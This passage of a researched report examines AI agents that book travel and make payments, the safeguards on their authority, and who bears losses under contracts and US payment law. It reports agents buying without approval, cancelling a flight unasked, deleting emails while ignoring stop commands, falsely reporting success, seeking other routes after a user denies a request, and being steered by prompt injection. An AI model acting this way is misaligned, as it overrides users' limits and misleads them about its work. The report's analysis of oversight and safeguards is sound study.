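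| Unwanted cancellation | Instinct's cancelled flight | On reading the seller's notice |
| False report of success or price | Operator's total of $19.68 | On checking the seller's record or card statement |
| Abandoned task | Instinct handing a job back | At once, if the agent admits it |

**Acting without approval** is the most common subject of these complaints. The agent's action is often related to the request, which makes limits on what it may do hard to enforce. For example, finding eggs and buying them involve nearly the same web pages, as do reading cancellation terms and cancelling.

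None of the cases involves a ticket in the wrong name. The live-site tests are better evidence of wrong dates than the calendar mistake, because Operator often chose a date one day off in those tests.

An unwanted cancellation can cost more than an unwanted purchase. The traveller may lose part of the old fare and then have to buy a new ticket at a higher price, if the flight still has seats. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) summarises the closest parallel outside travel. An agent running on OpenClaw, the scaffold used in ClawBench, deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, although she had set a rule against it. Her repeated remote commands to stop it failed, and she had to intervene at the machine itself. A traveller would have much less time to stop an agent from cancelling the wrong booking, because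 a cancellation takes one click.

False reports make the other failures harder to catch. In *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies of agents with tools and some autonomy, several agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Operator correctly reported that it had bought the eggs but gave the wrong price, so a user who relied on its report would have known to complain but not how much money was at stake.

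An abandoned task wastes the traveller's time, and a cheap fare may expire while the agent is trying. Agents may abandon more tasks as businesses turn them away. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants were having trouble managing automated reservation requests in November 2026, when Meta launched Muse there. Dave Strauss, a restaurateur, said he answered a call from a realistic voice that admitted to being an AI when asked, and he told it never to call again. Resy has banned all bots.

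An agent that does exactly what its user wants can still harm sellers and other customers. The Verge's ten reserved items are an example. If an airline offers free holds, a traveller's agent might similarly hold seats on six flights while the traveller decides, leaving fewer for everyone else.

### Why the incidents give no failure rate

These reports prove that a failure can happen, but a rate needs two more numbers: how many bookings agents attempted, and what share of the failures became public. If people report R failures out of N attempts, and a share q of all failures gets reported, the failure rate is

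R / (q × N)

According to Huxiu, Instinct's transactions had reached an annual pace of more than $1 billion by late September 2026, and about half of that was travel. At an assumed $400 per booking, that would be roughly 1.25 million travel bookings a year.

Instinct had actually made far fewer bookings, because an annual pace projects recent sales over a whole year and the company was growing by at least 10% a day. If sales had always grown at 10% a day, all its transactions up to then would equal only 11 days of sales at the latest pace, or about $30 million. Travel would account for $15 million of that, or roughly 38,000 bookings.

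The reports don't show what share of failures become public, so they can't establish the failure rate. One publicised flight cancellation in 38,000 bookings would be an excellent record if it were the only one, but the true rate would be about one in 38 if only one such failure in 1,000 became public. Someone whose flight is cancelled may post about it, complain privately to the company, or blame the airline. Successful bookings rarely attract attention, except from enthusiasts.

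Publicity also distorts which kinds of failure get reported. AI Incident Database's *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol* (2025) is based on a single press report, written by Fowler himself. If Operator had given up on buying the eggs, the failure probably would not have been catalogued. In ClawBench, by contrast, researchers recorded every attempt. The most common causes of failure in the runs they examined were blocked access and runs that ended before the order was placed.

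## Limits and checks on the authority to book and pay

Operator could buy the eggs without asking because only the model enforced the rule to ask first. Other safeguards don't depend on the model's behavior, because a bank, a seller or ordinary software enforces them.

### Confirmation steps

Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces the rule as OpenAI gave it to Operator. The model had to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or an appointment. OpenAI told it not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart. Under this rule, an agent booking the Chicago trip would ask once, just before placing the order, when the price and seat are known.

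The confirmation check fails if the model does not recognise the final step. In May 2025, three months after the egg purchase, OpenAI reported that Operator now asked for confirmation in 100% of the financial transactions in its test set. That is an improvement, but an agent with a perfect score on 100 transactions, for example, could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

A scaffold can hold back every payment until the user approves it, as the safeguard by Cuadron and colleagues is meant to do. The model then doesn't need to remember the rule, but the scaffold has to cover every way of paying. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a set of interviews with software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. An agent that cannot pay on the airline's site might try a reseller's.

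A confirmation step stops purchases the traveller didn't want at all, if the traveller reads the request. The traveller can catch a wrong date only if the request shows the date. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products have shown only "Allow this action?", with no context. A useful request for the Chicago ticket would show the weekday and date, both airports, the passenger's name, the total including the seat fee, and the refund terms, next to the traveller's original words.

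Sherwood News reports that OpenAI's Operator made a consequential mistake 13% of the time in 100 sample tasks, such as ordering the wrong food or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. It also reports OpenAI's early estimate that its safeguards cut this rate by about 90%. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists confirmation requests among those safeguards. A reduction that large is only realistic if users notice most of the mistakes when the agent asks them to confirm.

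### Whether people read what they approve

The largest measurement of how carefully people review permission requests comes from programming. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people approve by habit. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

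An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the total only to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the automatic check, and the testers may have been careless because they were not protecting their own work. A traveller is likely to check a $265 charge more carefully than a tester checks a line of code.

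Smaller studies of similar tools found the same habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users reported reading permission requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking first, and in 31, the permission request didn't explain what the action would do.

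In a study for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day that included an airport trip. The study took place in August 2026. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The seven unnecessary ones included buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

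| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules did worst, mainly because people avoided committing to them. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps they assumed their rules had already filtered out anything bad. Some of the difference could also be due to recruitment, since Yan assigned all the later participants to this group.

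People used some judgment in these approvals. In the group that had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. They seem to have judged actions by whether they looked useful rather than whether they had asked for them. This is a problem for a traveller with a fixed budget, who might approve insurance they hadn't asked for because it looks useful. However, nobody in the study was spending their own money.

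In the same study, each approval request took about eight seconds on average (142/18). People who had to approve everything completed 94.1% of the necessary actions, compared with 96.9% when a model screened first, so the extra requests reduced completion by less than three percentage points. The loss per request was higher in the screened group, where the model referred only three necessary actions to the user and people must have denied about one in nine of those requests. A traveller who wrongly refuses a payment has no ticket, but can usually try again if the fare is still available.

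People may review an agent's requests more carefully if it asks less often and presents a whole plan for approval. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan can just mean preferring another approach, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors users catch, but they evidently engage more with plans. A complete itinerary is more like a plan than a single command, and a traveller who approves one itinerary per trip has less reason to tire of requests than someone whose agent asks about every click.

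### Leaving payment to the user

If the agent fills in the forms and the traveller enters the card details, the agent can't complete a purchase by mistake, as long as the site has no saved card and the traveller's account holds no credit. This is a stronger barrier than asking the traveller to approve the purchase with a yes or no. But it takes more of the traveller's time, and an agent working overnight has to wait until the traveller is available, when the fare may have risen.

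Many people seem willing to check a purchase before it becomes final. Forkast cites an April 2026 Product.ai survey of 1,463 American online shoppers, in which 86% preferred to do so and 42% would not trust an AI to complete a purchase above $25. PYMNTS's *Google's Agentic Wallet* describes a feature that speeds up this step by letting people use another device to approve a purchase made on a desktop computer.

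Paying by hand does not correct a wrong date already in the form. Like any check on payments, it also does not catch cancellations or free reservations.

### Access tokens instead of passwords

An access token is a piece of data that a site issues to a program as proof of permission. Unlike a password, it can be limited to certain actions, so a site can grant permission to browse and permission to buy separately, as Mastercard suggests. It can also expire after a set time, and the user can withdraw it without changing the password.

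Companies are starting to discourage agents from signing in with customers' passwords. In November 2026, American Express told customers that agents using their credentials to sign in "may no longer be able to connect", according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026).

Tokens are only as narrow as the permissions a site offers. If an airline has one permission for managing bookings, a token that lets an agent change a seat may also let it cancel the flight. Yan tested how well broad levels such as "read", "write" and "admin" describe what 120 tools do. The levels matched people's full descriptions for 16.7% of the tools, while a language model reading each tool's documentation matched them for 72.5%. The set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so both figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary tools.

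A token reflects what the user allowed when setting it up, which may have been weeks earlier. If it permits booking, the agent can still book a flight when the user has asked it only to search, or book the wrong flight when asked to book one. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do.

### Single-use cards with a spending cap

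A single-use card limits the damage from a bad purchase or a stolen card number. Stripe introduced a toolkit that issues a one-time debit card for each purchase, but *Agents of Commerce* notes that it works only with Stripe's payment system and with particular models and scaffolds. Trusted Agents' *The Agentic Shift* describes a related Stripe product, the shared payment token, which lets an agent pay a participating seller without holding the card details. In September 2026, a coalition of global banks included exposed card details among the risks it raised (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

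For the Chicago trip, a single-use card capped at $300 would block a $500 ticket, as well as a second ticket if the agent retried after a slow response. It would not block a $265 ticket for the wrong Friday, or $25 of unwanted insurance added to the correct ticket.

The traveller could set the cap at exactly $265, which would block payment for the insurance. But the payment would also fail if the fare rose by $3 before checkout, and the agent would have to ask for a new approval. A tight cap therefore suits a purchase the traveller is watching, while an overnight purchase needs a slightly higher one. Either cap works only if the traveller first removes any other card saved in the account.

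### Automatic checks before a write action

Ordinary software can compare an order with the request just before the agent submits it. For the Chicago ticket, it could refuse to continue unless all of these were true:

- The departure date is the Friday that the traveller confirmed.
- The journey has one segment and ends at O'Hare or Midway.
- The passenger's name matches the saved identity document.
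- The order contains the flight and an aisle seat and nothing else, and the total is below $300.
- The traveller has no existing ticket for the same trip.

Software that compares the order with a record of the traveller's request works the same way every time, and it would catch the one-day date errors that were common on live booking sites. But the record has to be correct. If the agent wrote down the wrong Friday at the start, the order will match the record and pass the check. The traveller should therefore confirm the record once, before the search. The check also can't establish that the flight is the cheapest unless the software runs its own search.

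Fixed rules work less well for judging whether the user wanted an action at all, as with the flight that Instinct cancelled. A language model can judge this, and the screening model in Yan's study flagged all seven unrequested actions. But it only referred them to the user, who approved 46% of them. Software that refuses an action outside the request, and makes the traveller change the request before trying again, would have stopped all seven.

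Yan also built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of consequence. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

### Signed mandates: the Agent Payments Protocol

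A signed mandate is meant to let the companies that take the money check the user's approval. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys. In AP2, a mandate is a cryptographically signed digital record, and changing it after signing makes the signature invalid.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification, uses two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the seller, the amount and the card, and goes to the user's wallet provider, the company that processes the seller's payments and, where applicable, the card network. (Descriptions from the launch, such as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, list three mandates, for intent, cart and payment.)

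AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. The user must therefore give approval on a screen run by ordinary software without a language model. The agent can propose what appears there but can't sign for the user.

If the traveller is present, the Chicago booking goes like this:

1. The agent finds the $265 nonstop with a free aisle seat. The airline sends back an order with the airline's own signature.
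2. The approval screen shows the order and the card. The traveller approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen signs both mandates.
3. The wallet provider checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
4. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the airline, which compares the mandate with its current order and starts the payment.
5. The processor checks that the payment belongs to that order. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

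A hash, a short code computed from the airline's order, links the two mandates. Changing anything in the order changes the code. If the agent added insurance after the approval, the codes would no longer match and the airline would have to refuse the purchase. The card network needs only the code, so it doesn't have to learn where the traveller is going.

| Information | Approval screen | Airline | Wallet provider and card network |
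|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, date and seat | As listed in the order | Yes | Only the code |
| Seller and amount | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Card | A description | A payment token | Yes |
| $300 limit, if the traveller is absent | Yes | Not in the checkout mandate | Yes |

An order for the wrong Friday can pass through all five steps with every signature valid if the traveller approves it without noticing the mistake. The protocol also leaves the contents of the order to the seller and the wider shopping system, so it doesn't guarantee that the screen will show the weekday or the refund terms prominently.

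### When the traveller is absent

If the traveller wants the agent to watch fares overnight and buy a ticket, there is no order to approve yet. The traveller therefore signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions and name the one agent that may use them. When the agent finds a fare that meets the conditions, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key and presents both sets. The airline checks the order against the conditions in the open checkout mandate, and the wallet provider does the same for the payment.

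The built-in conditions suit shopping for shoes better than booking flights:

| What the traveller wants | Built-in condition | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Under $300 in total | Amount range | The limit on this payment |
| Bought from the airline, not a reseller | Allowed merchants | Only the sellers on the list |
| A nonstop on Friday | Acceptable items | Only flights the traveller approved by name or number |
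| Aisle seat, no insurance | Items and quantities | Both, if the airline lists extras as separate items |
| The cheapest such flight | None | Nothing |

The condition on items is stricter than a spending cap. The order must contain the listed items in the right quantities and nothing more, so a separate $25 insurance item would violate the condition. To allow "any nonstop on Friday", the agent would have to list every suitable flight in advance, under identifiers that stay the same while fares change. Developers can define new conditions, such as limits on stops and departure dates, but airlines would then have to support them. An airline that is unsure whether an order fits can also return an error that brings the traveller back to approve it directly.

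The built-in "execution date" condition is easy to misread. It limits when the payment takes place, not when the plane leaves, so setting it to Friday would not prevent the agent from buying a ticket for Saturday. Amounts could also cause mistakes. The documentation defines the upper limit in cents, so $300 should be entered as 30000, but one of its examples writes the limit as 100.50. A developer who followed that example and entered 300 would authorise only $3.

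The risk that an agent will buy twice is also higher when the user is absent. AP2 forbids the agent to use the same open mandate for a second order unless the seller or processor has rejected the first. The agent's software has to enforce this rule. Wallet providers and networks may also reject duplicates, but they don't have to. AP2 also recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows. Its sample mandates last one hour, which is too short for an agent to watch fares overnight.

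### A record of a purchase nobody approved

Luitel (August 2026) argued in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that such records can be accurate and still leave a dispute unresolved. In one example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge, but none of these records connects the charge to the limits of the task.

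This describes purchases made through ordinary logins and access tokens well, including the egg purchase. It applies less well to a purchase made entirely through AP2, where the seller must receive a valid checkout mandate before completing the order. A user who only asked for a search would never have signed one, so the purchase should fail. Luitel accepts that AP2 meets some of the requirements for a reliable record.

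AP2 depends on sellers adopting it, and many don't require it. If the agent can also reach a site where the traveller has a saved card, it can buy there without a mandate. To prevent this, the traveller would need both AP2 and a login that doesn't allow purchases.

The criticism is also harder to answer when the user did sign. The agent turns the traveller's words into conditions, and the specification doesn't cover how. If the agent listed the wrong Friday's flights and the traveller approved them, the mandate proves that the traveller signed for those flights, but not what the traveller had asked for. Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request along with the approved conditions. Comparing them would help investigators establish whether the agent or the traveller made the mistake.

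Even complete records don't determine who pays, and a signed mandate doesn't guarantee the traveller a refund. AP2 doesn't specify how companies should resolve disputes or how long they must keep the evidence. These omissions aren't technical flaws, because a protocol can't allocate losses without contracts or law behind it.

### The card networks' schemes

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol focuses on identity. The agent signs its messages so that a seller can tell a recognised agent from an unknown program. This could reduce how often live websites block agents, but a recognised agent can still book the wrong day. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is closer to AP2 because it records what the user authorised.

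*Pain Points and Open Problems* argues that Visa's protocol, AP2 and systems based on shared payment tokens are incompatible, so a seller that wants to serve every kind of agent has to implement several of them. Some may converge, since agentpaymentsprotocol.eu reports that Mastercard and Visa chair a FIDO working group developing common standards based on AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

Visa has also brought its payments into ChatGPT. According to Beeble, these work at any seller that accepts Visa, and the network's standard dispute rules apply. An agent can therefore spend at far more places than under a scheme that sellers must join, but fewer sellers check a mandate first.

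### What a check is worth

A simple calculation shows how much protection is worth paying for. If a share p of bookings go wrong, each wrong booking costs L on average, and a check catches a share d of them before the loss, the expected loss per booking is

p × L × (1 − d)

If 3% of bookings are wrong and each error loses $200 on average, the expected loss without a check is $6 per booking. A check that catches four in five errors cuts this to $1.20, saving $4.80. The error rate and average loss are illustrative because no study has measured either for consumer bookings.

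There is a strong case for asking travellers to approve a booking once before payment, even if most of them barely look at the request. If they caught only 13.6% of wrong bookings, like the testers in Anthropic's study, the request would still save about 82 cents per booking. Eight seconds of a traveller's time, valued at $30 an hour, costs about 7 cents.

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Two independent checks that each catch four in five errors would cut the expected loss from $1.20 with one check to 24 cents. If both missed the same errors, the loss would stay at $1.20. The coding study suggests that shared misses are a real concern, because people caught only 5% of the commands the automatic check had missed.

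Rare, large losses change the answer. Suppose that one booking in 1,000 leads to a loss of $6,000, perhaps because a hostile page captures the card details. That adds $6 per booking to the expected loss, as much as all the ordinary errors. A check on dates and names may never catch this kind of problem.

| Protection | Ordinary errors | Rare large loss | Total per booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | $6.00 | $12.00 |
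| Check that catches 4 in 5 ordinary errors | $1.20 | $6.00 | $7.20 |
| Same check and a $300 single-use card | $1.20 | $0.30 | $1.50 |

The check now removes only 40% of the expected loss. The capped card prevents none of the attacks, but it removes most of the rest of the expected loss by reducing each loss from $6,000 to $300.

The average is also less useful to one person than to a company. A firm that makes 100,000 bookings can expect about 100 of the large losses and budget $600,000 for them. A traveller who books ten trips a year has about a 1% chance each year of losing $6,000, and may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. Testing can easily miss the risk, since a trial of 1,000 bookings would have a 37% chance of containing no such loss.

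If an agent lost a family $6,000 by cancelling their existing tickets, a spending cap on its card would not prevent the loss, but an access token that doesn't allow cancellations would.

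## Airline terms, payment law and who bears the loss

A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose, but contracts and laws determine whether the traveller, the airline, the bank or the agent's maker bears the loss. Airlines can also use their contracts to forbid agents altogether. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines added such a ban to its contract of carriage, the terms every passenger accepts by buying a ticket.

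### United's ban

*United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes United's new clause, which prohibits "the use of AI Agents to make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy any other product or service. The definition of an agent includes assistants and AI browsers that act wholly or partly on their own, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". If Travel Weekly's reporter had used Comet on United's website instead of Southwest's, the purchase would have broken this rule even though the reporter approved it. The clause probably also covers an agent that fills in the form and leaves payment to the traveller.

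The rules on searching are less clear. The definition mentions agents that search for flights, but the clause forbids only making, changing or servicing a ticket and buying things. Someone who lets an agent search and then books by hand doesn't seem to break it, but they may still break the website's rules. *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026) reports that United's updated terms require written permission for AI agents. Schlappig warns that the contract's broad wording could also affect tools that look for flights bookable with miles.

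United's penalty for using an unauthorised agent falls on the traveller. The airline can cancel any reservation that such an agent made or modified, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*. Even if the agent bought the right ticket to Chicago, the traveller could lose the seat, perhaps after other fares have risen. The January 2025 version of United's contract, *Contract of Carriage Document* (United Airlines, 2025), already let the airline cancel the reservations of passengers who broke its rules. It also excluded liability for indirect losses, such as an unused hotel room, unless the law required otherwise.

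Under that version, changes to the contract also did not apply to tickets issued before the changes took effect. If United has kept this rule, a traveller who bought a ticket before 11 November could argue that the contract still lets an agent change the ticket.

Security is the first of United's two stated reasons for the ban. United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) warns that sharing a login with an outside assistant can expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases, account changes or use of miles. Operator's egg purchase and the flight that Instinct reportedly cancelled suggest the worry about unintended actions is reasonable, but United could address much of it with access tokens.

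The second reason is federal regulation. United gives the example of check-in, when a person has to acknowledge that their bags contain no banned substances. An agent could stop at that screen and leave the acknowledgement to the passenger, so this requirement supports limiting what agents do at check-in more than it supports banning supervised bookings.

Critics suspect a commercial motive. The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that United doesn't want another powerful intermediary on top of Google, price-comparison sites and online travel agencies. He also pointed out that agents have caused a surge in flight searches, which cost airlines money. Cross says that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has openly made the same commercial argument.

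The scope of the ban supports the critics. United is also restricting agents that book through travel agencies and aggregators, where a traveller can usually buy a ticket without giving anyone a United password. Security can't fully explain this restriction, although an agent can still buy the wrong ticket from an agency. The restriction could affect any agent United hasn't authorised, whether it books through tool calls or a browser.

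### What other companies allow

Cross reports that Southwest has built a plugin that lets ChatGPT users browse its flights and continue to its website. This lets an agent show flights, but it doesn't amount to letting the agent buy them. Delta's own assistant, Delta Concierge, can book and change flights once a customer has logged in, but Delta has no partnership that lets outside agents such as ChatGPT or Muse book directly on its platforms.

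Online travel agencies have more reason to welcome agents, because they earn money from bookings that start elsewhere. Expedia already partners with Perplexity, and Cross mentions unconfirmed reports of talks between OpenAI and both Expedia and Booking.com. Amazon and JPMorgan Chase block unauthorised agents on their platforms.

In November 2025 Amazon also sued Perplexity in San Francisco because Perplexity's Comet browser was shopping in customers' Amazon accounts, allegedly while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar California law. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has that customer's permissions.

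In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win because Comet had permission from users, but not from Amazon, to enter the users' accounts. She ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. Later that month the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, temporarily paused that order. Neither ruling was a final judgment on whether Comet broke the law.

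Amazon can cite *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company could no longer rely on users' consent to enter their Facebook accounts once Facebook had told it to stop. If courts apply the same reasoning to agents, an airline could use computer-access law against an agent's maker even when every traveller had agreed to the bookings. The traveller would instead risk a cancelled ticket or a closed account.

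### Undoing a ticket for the wrong day

Suppose the traveller asks on Tuesday for a nonstop to Chicago "on Friday", and the agent buys a $265 ticket for the wrong day. The cheapest remedy is to cancel under the federal 24-hour rule, but the rule applies only if the agent booked a flight at least seven days away.

| The agent booked | Days until departure | Does the 24-hour rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
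| Saturday of the same week | 4 | No |
| Friday of the following week | 10 | Yes |

Because of the rule's one-week condition, a larger mistake can be cheaper to fix than a smaller one.

United's 2025 contract required passengers to buy the ticket when they reserved it. It gave a full refund to those who asked within 24 hours of ticketing, provided they had bought the ticket directly from United. If a language-model agent books through a travel agency, the traveller may therefore lose this refund, even when the fare is identical, unless the agency has a similar policy.

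If an agent buys a ticket at 2 a.m. on Wednesday and the traveller opens the confirmation email at 8 p.m. that day, they have six hours left of a 24-hour cancellation window.

After that, the fare rules apply. United dropped change fees in 2020 for most standard economy tickets within the United States, but passengers still pay any difference in fare, and basic economy tickets have stricter limits. If the right flight now costs $320, a traveller with a changeable ticket pays another $55. A traveller whose ticket can't be changed or refunded has to buy the $320 ticket as well, and spends $585 in total.

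Under its 2025 contract, United automatically cancels a reservation within 72 hours if it lacks a passenger's full first and last name. An agent that enters only an initial could therefore lose the seat before the traveller notices the mistake. The contract doesn't guarantee seat assignments, so a missing aisle seat isn't necessarily the agent's fault.

The airline has more power to undo its mistakes than the passenger does. If United sells a ticket at an obviously wrong fare, its contract lets it cancel the sale and refund the passenger, though it must also repay reasonable expenses the passenger can document. A passenger whose agent makes an obvious mistake has no equivalent right after the first 24 hours.

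A traveller who wants to sue United must first complain to the airline and give it 60 days to respond. Waiting for that response before contacting the card issuer could mean missing the federal deadline for reporting a credit card billing error, which is 60 days after the issuer sent the first statement showing the charge.

### A payment the traveller did not want

If a traveller disputes the charge, the bank will first ask whether the payment was authorised. American law has separate rules for debit and credit cards, but the traveller's position is weak under both if the agent had permission to buy a ticket and bought the wrong one.

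**Debit cards** come under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from bank accounts. A payment is unauthorised if somebody other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes payments by anyone to whom the customer gave the card, code or other means of access, and the customer is responsible for those payments until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make them. In the official commentary's example, a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority they were given, and the customer is fully liable.

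If an agent counts as such a person, the customer pays when it buys the wrong flight, and perhaps even when it buys a flight after being told only to search. Disconnecting the agent in its own settings might not end this liability, because the exception applies only if the customer notifies the bank.

But the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and a language model is neither. This leaves room for at least three readings:

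- The agent is a tool, like a browser. The customer therefore made the payment, and nobody else started it.
- The company that runs the agent is the person. The customer gave that company access, so it is in the position of the co-worker.
- The company is the person, but the customer gave it only a login to a shop, not the card or bank code itself. The exclusion then doesn't apply, and a purchase that the customer had forbidden could be unauthorised.

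Only the third reading helps the customer, and even then the customer must have received no benefit. The dozen eggs Fowler received were a benefit, and an airline ticket in the traveller's own name arguably is too, although a ticket for the wrong day seems of little use to someone who can't travel then.

Under Regulation Z, someone else's use of a **credit card** is unauthorised if that person has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. A person has apparent authority if the cardholder's own conduct gave others good reason to believe that person was allowed to use the card. State law usually determines whether apparent authority exists. The regulation's commentary also makes cardholders liable when someone they trusted with the card uses it in ways they didn't allow, unless they have told the issuer to stop accepting that person's charges.

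A traveller might log an agent in to an airline account with a saved credit card, tell it only to compare fares and find that it has bought a ticket. The agent had no actual authority to buy. The airline can argue that the agent had apparent authority, because the airline saw a valid login and a card that the traveller had saved for purchases, and could not see the instruction. The traveller can reply that a login shows only that the agent was allowed into the account. A record of the original instruction, or a signed mandate if there was one, would help to show the agent's actual authority but wouldn't settle what the airline could reasonably believe.

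| | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that makes a payment authorised | Actual | Actual, implied or apparent |
| Someone with access goes beyond their instructions | Customer pays until the bank has notice | Customer pays until the issuer has notice |
| Customer's maximum loss after a theft | $50 if reported within two business days of learning of it; up to $500 or more if later | $50 |
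| Money during the dispute | Has left the account; the bank must usually credit it provisionally if it needs more than 10 business days | Customer may withhold the disputed amount |

The limits in the third row are valuable when a criminal steals a card number through a hostile page and uses it elsewhere, because the traveller never gave the criminal access. The case is harder when a prompt injection makes the traveller's own agent buy something with the saved card. The bank could say the agent exceeded its authority, while the customer could say the attacker committed fraud. Existing examples involving thieves and careless relatives don't clearly cover this situation.

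A credit card customer can also report a billing error, such as a charge for services that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This would help if the airline took the money and issued no ticket. It would help much less if the agent booked the wrong Friday, since the airline can show an order for that day and a matching ticket. If United cancelled a ticket because an agent had bought it, and United kept the fare, the traveller would have a better argument, but United could point to the ban in its contract.

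A traveller may find it easier to get a refund for unwanted extras than for the ticket, depending on who selected them. US airline rules forbid a seller to add an optional service automatically and leave the customer to remove it. If the $25 insurance was already ticked when the agent reached the page, the seller may have broken this rule. If the agent ticked the box, the traveller again has to argue about whether the agent had the authority to do so.

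### What banks say about customers' agents

Banks haven't settled these questions either. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes a 2026 conference panel where the open questions included how a bank can confirm that an agent has authority and who absorbs the loss when the agent makes a mistake.

Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the American bank Truist, built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that the bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his, because an agent can use the customer's phone, internet address and login. This affects disputes as well as security, because a customer who claims that an agent acted without permission needs other evidence if the bank's records look exactly like an ordinary purchase.

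Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, listed four facts that a bank would need to confirm:

1. The right human is behind the request.
2. The right agent is acting for that person.
3. The agent has permission to act.
4. The customer meant the agent to do what it did.

A login can at best answer the first question, and a token tied to one agent can help with the next two. The fourth is the hardest. A ticket for the wrong Friday falls under it, because the agent has permission to buy a ticket but the customer never meant it to buy that one.

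Athinathan said that regulators have not agreed on who is responsible when an agent enables fraud or fails, and wants banks to send agents through one controlled "choke point" until regulators set rules. Ward expects new regulation to follow "a new set of accidents". Ward also sees corporate treasury systems as a model, since they already give software limited authority to move money and log what it does.

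Some companies state in their terms who is liable for an agent's actions. The brokerage Robinhood, which launched accounts for customers' agents in May 2026, keeps the agent's money in a separate account with hard spending limits and lets the customer shut the agent off with one tap. These controls reduce the possible loss, but under the contract the customer accepts "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent".

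### Contracts made by software

In the United States, a traveller can't invalidate a ticket contract just because a program bought the ticket. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 provides that a contract isn't invalid solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The term covers any program that acts without a person reviewing the action at the time, so it can include a booking agent working overnight.

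Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they did or read the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. In 1999 the law's drafters were thinking mainly of programs that follow fixed instructions, but their official comments mention that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously. They left it to courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

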